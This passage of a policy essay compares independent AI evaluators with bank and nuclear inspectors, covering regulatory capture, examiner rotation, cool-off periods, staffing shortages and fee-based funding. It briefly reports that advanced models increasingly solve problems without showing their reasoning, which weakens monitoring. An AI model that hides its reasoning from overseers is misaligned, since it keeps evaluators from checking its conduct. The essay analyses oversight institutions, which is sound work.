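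But a bank can't send its examiners away, because federal law gives them the right to be there. Their agency can also order the bank to change its practices. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That is correct, although expelling METR after such a public promise would be embarrassing. METR's one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, is that it can warn the public. The warning will be persuasive only if enough of the evidence is left after redaction.

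Even regulators with legal power can fail to get their findings acted on. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review that April. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. Labs and evaluators should track how many findings remain open and for how long.

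Examiners can also come to see things from the bank's point of view, a problem called regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. One person he interviewed described seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. AI evaluators may be more vulnerable to capture because they often know the people they assess. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of those employees.

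Regulators try to limit capture by rotating staff. The OCC generally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank after five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which posts at least two resident inspectors to each US nuclear plant, lets them stay at one plant for up to seven years. One interviewee's impression that capture can begin within three weeks isn't enough to establish it, but if it's correct, these limits are far too long to prevent capture.

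Short terms also have a drawback, because evaluators need time to learn how a lab works. If this takes a month, an evaluator would be fully useful for only about 28% of a six-week pilot, compared with 75% of a four-month term and 96% of a two-year term. A term of around two years would therefore lose little to training. Charnock et al. also suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the lab should periodically review the embedded team's findings, which could catch signs of capture before the term ends.

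Some senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar waiting period for AI evaluators, mainly to stop them from taking a lab's secrets to its competitors. OpenAI's program also has rules on cool-off periods. Such a rule should cover jobs at the lab an evaluator assessed as well as at its rivals, to protect the evaluator's independence. It would deter some good applicants, so the evaluator's employer might have to pay them during the waiting period.

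A permanent right to inspect is much less useful without staff to carry out the inspections. US bank regulators can set their own pay scales, above those of most federal agencies, but still struggle to fill posts. In April 2023 one of these regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, reviewed its supervision of Signature Bank, which had just failed. It found that since 2020 an average of 40% of the posts for examining large banks in its New York region had been empty or filled by temporary staff.

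### What nuclear inspectors missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognized their significance or fully passed the information on to others at the agency. The inspectors had access to the plant and legal authority, but they also needed better training and communication.

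AI evaluators could miss a warning sign in the same way, particularly in a system they have just learned to use. A lab's board could check for this by, for example, having someone outside the safety teams plant a harmless flaw in a copy of the monitoring system.

### Recruiting for public institutes

Governments need many of the same people. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top of that range is about a third of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, although the jobs aren't equivalent. The institute offers a public mission and government backing instead, which evidently attract some people who could earn more at a lab.

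The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has been less stable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the department changed the center's name and mission that June. By April 2026 the center was about to get a new director, Chris Fall, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A researcher considering a job there has to wonder whether her work would continue after the next change of leadership.

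When the European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024, it planned a staff of more than 140. That total includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, so it is a poor guide to how many people can test a model. None of the three bodies appears to publish an attrition rate for its technical staff, so it is impossible to tell whether they are losing people faster than they can train replacements.

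In the US, the proposed SAFE AI Act would go further than any of these bodies by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

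A law like this would remove the main weakness of METR's position, which is that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. It would also make recruitment harder. Six evaluators at each of five labs is 30 people, and with two-year terms the government would need 15 replacements every year. Charnock and colleagues note that relatively few organizations are qualified to do these assessments even now. The government might fill its posts by taking people from METR and the UK institute, which would do little for oversight as a whole.

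### The skills are getting scarcer

The work is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading it. Evaluators who could once learn much from a model's written reasoning now have to design experiments or study the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues think judging whether today's safety methods will work on future models takes the expertise of a senior alignment researcher, the sort of person labs most want to hire.

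Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators of AI agents need to test the surrounding software as well as the model. EconoTimes reports that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the whole agent is expensive, and the methods are still developing.

Labs can easily outbid the organizations that assess them, much as military contractors outbid the Air Force for sensor operators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. METR has much less money, though its finances are healthy for a nonprofit. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

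Anthropic also looks to the consulting firm Accenture for evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The money could train many new evaluators. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, a principle that will be difficult to uphold with Accenture.

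Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support it. Bank and nuclear regulation offer one model. The OCC pays for its examiners with compulsory fees from banks, and the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A similar fee on AI labs could fund salaries for evaluators that compete with the labs' own. A public body would have to set the fee and choose the evaluators, so that no lab could cut the budget of a team that had criticized it.
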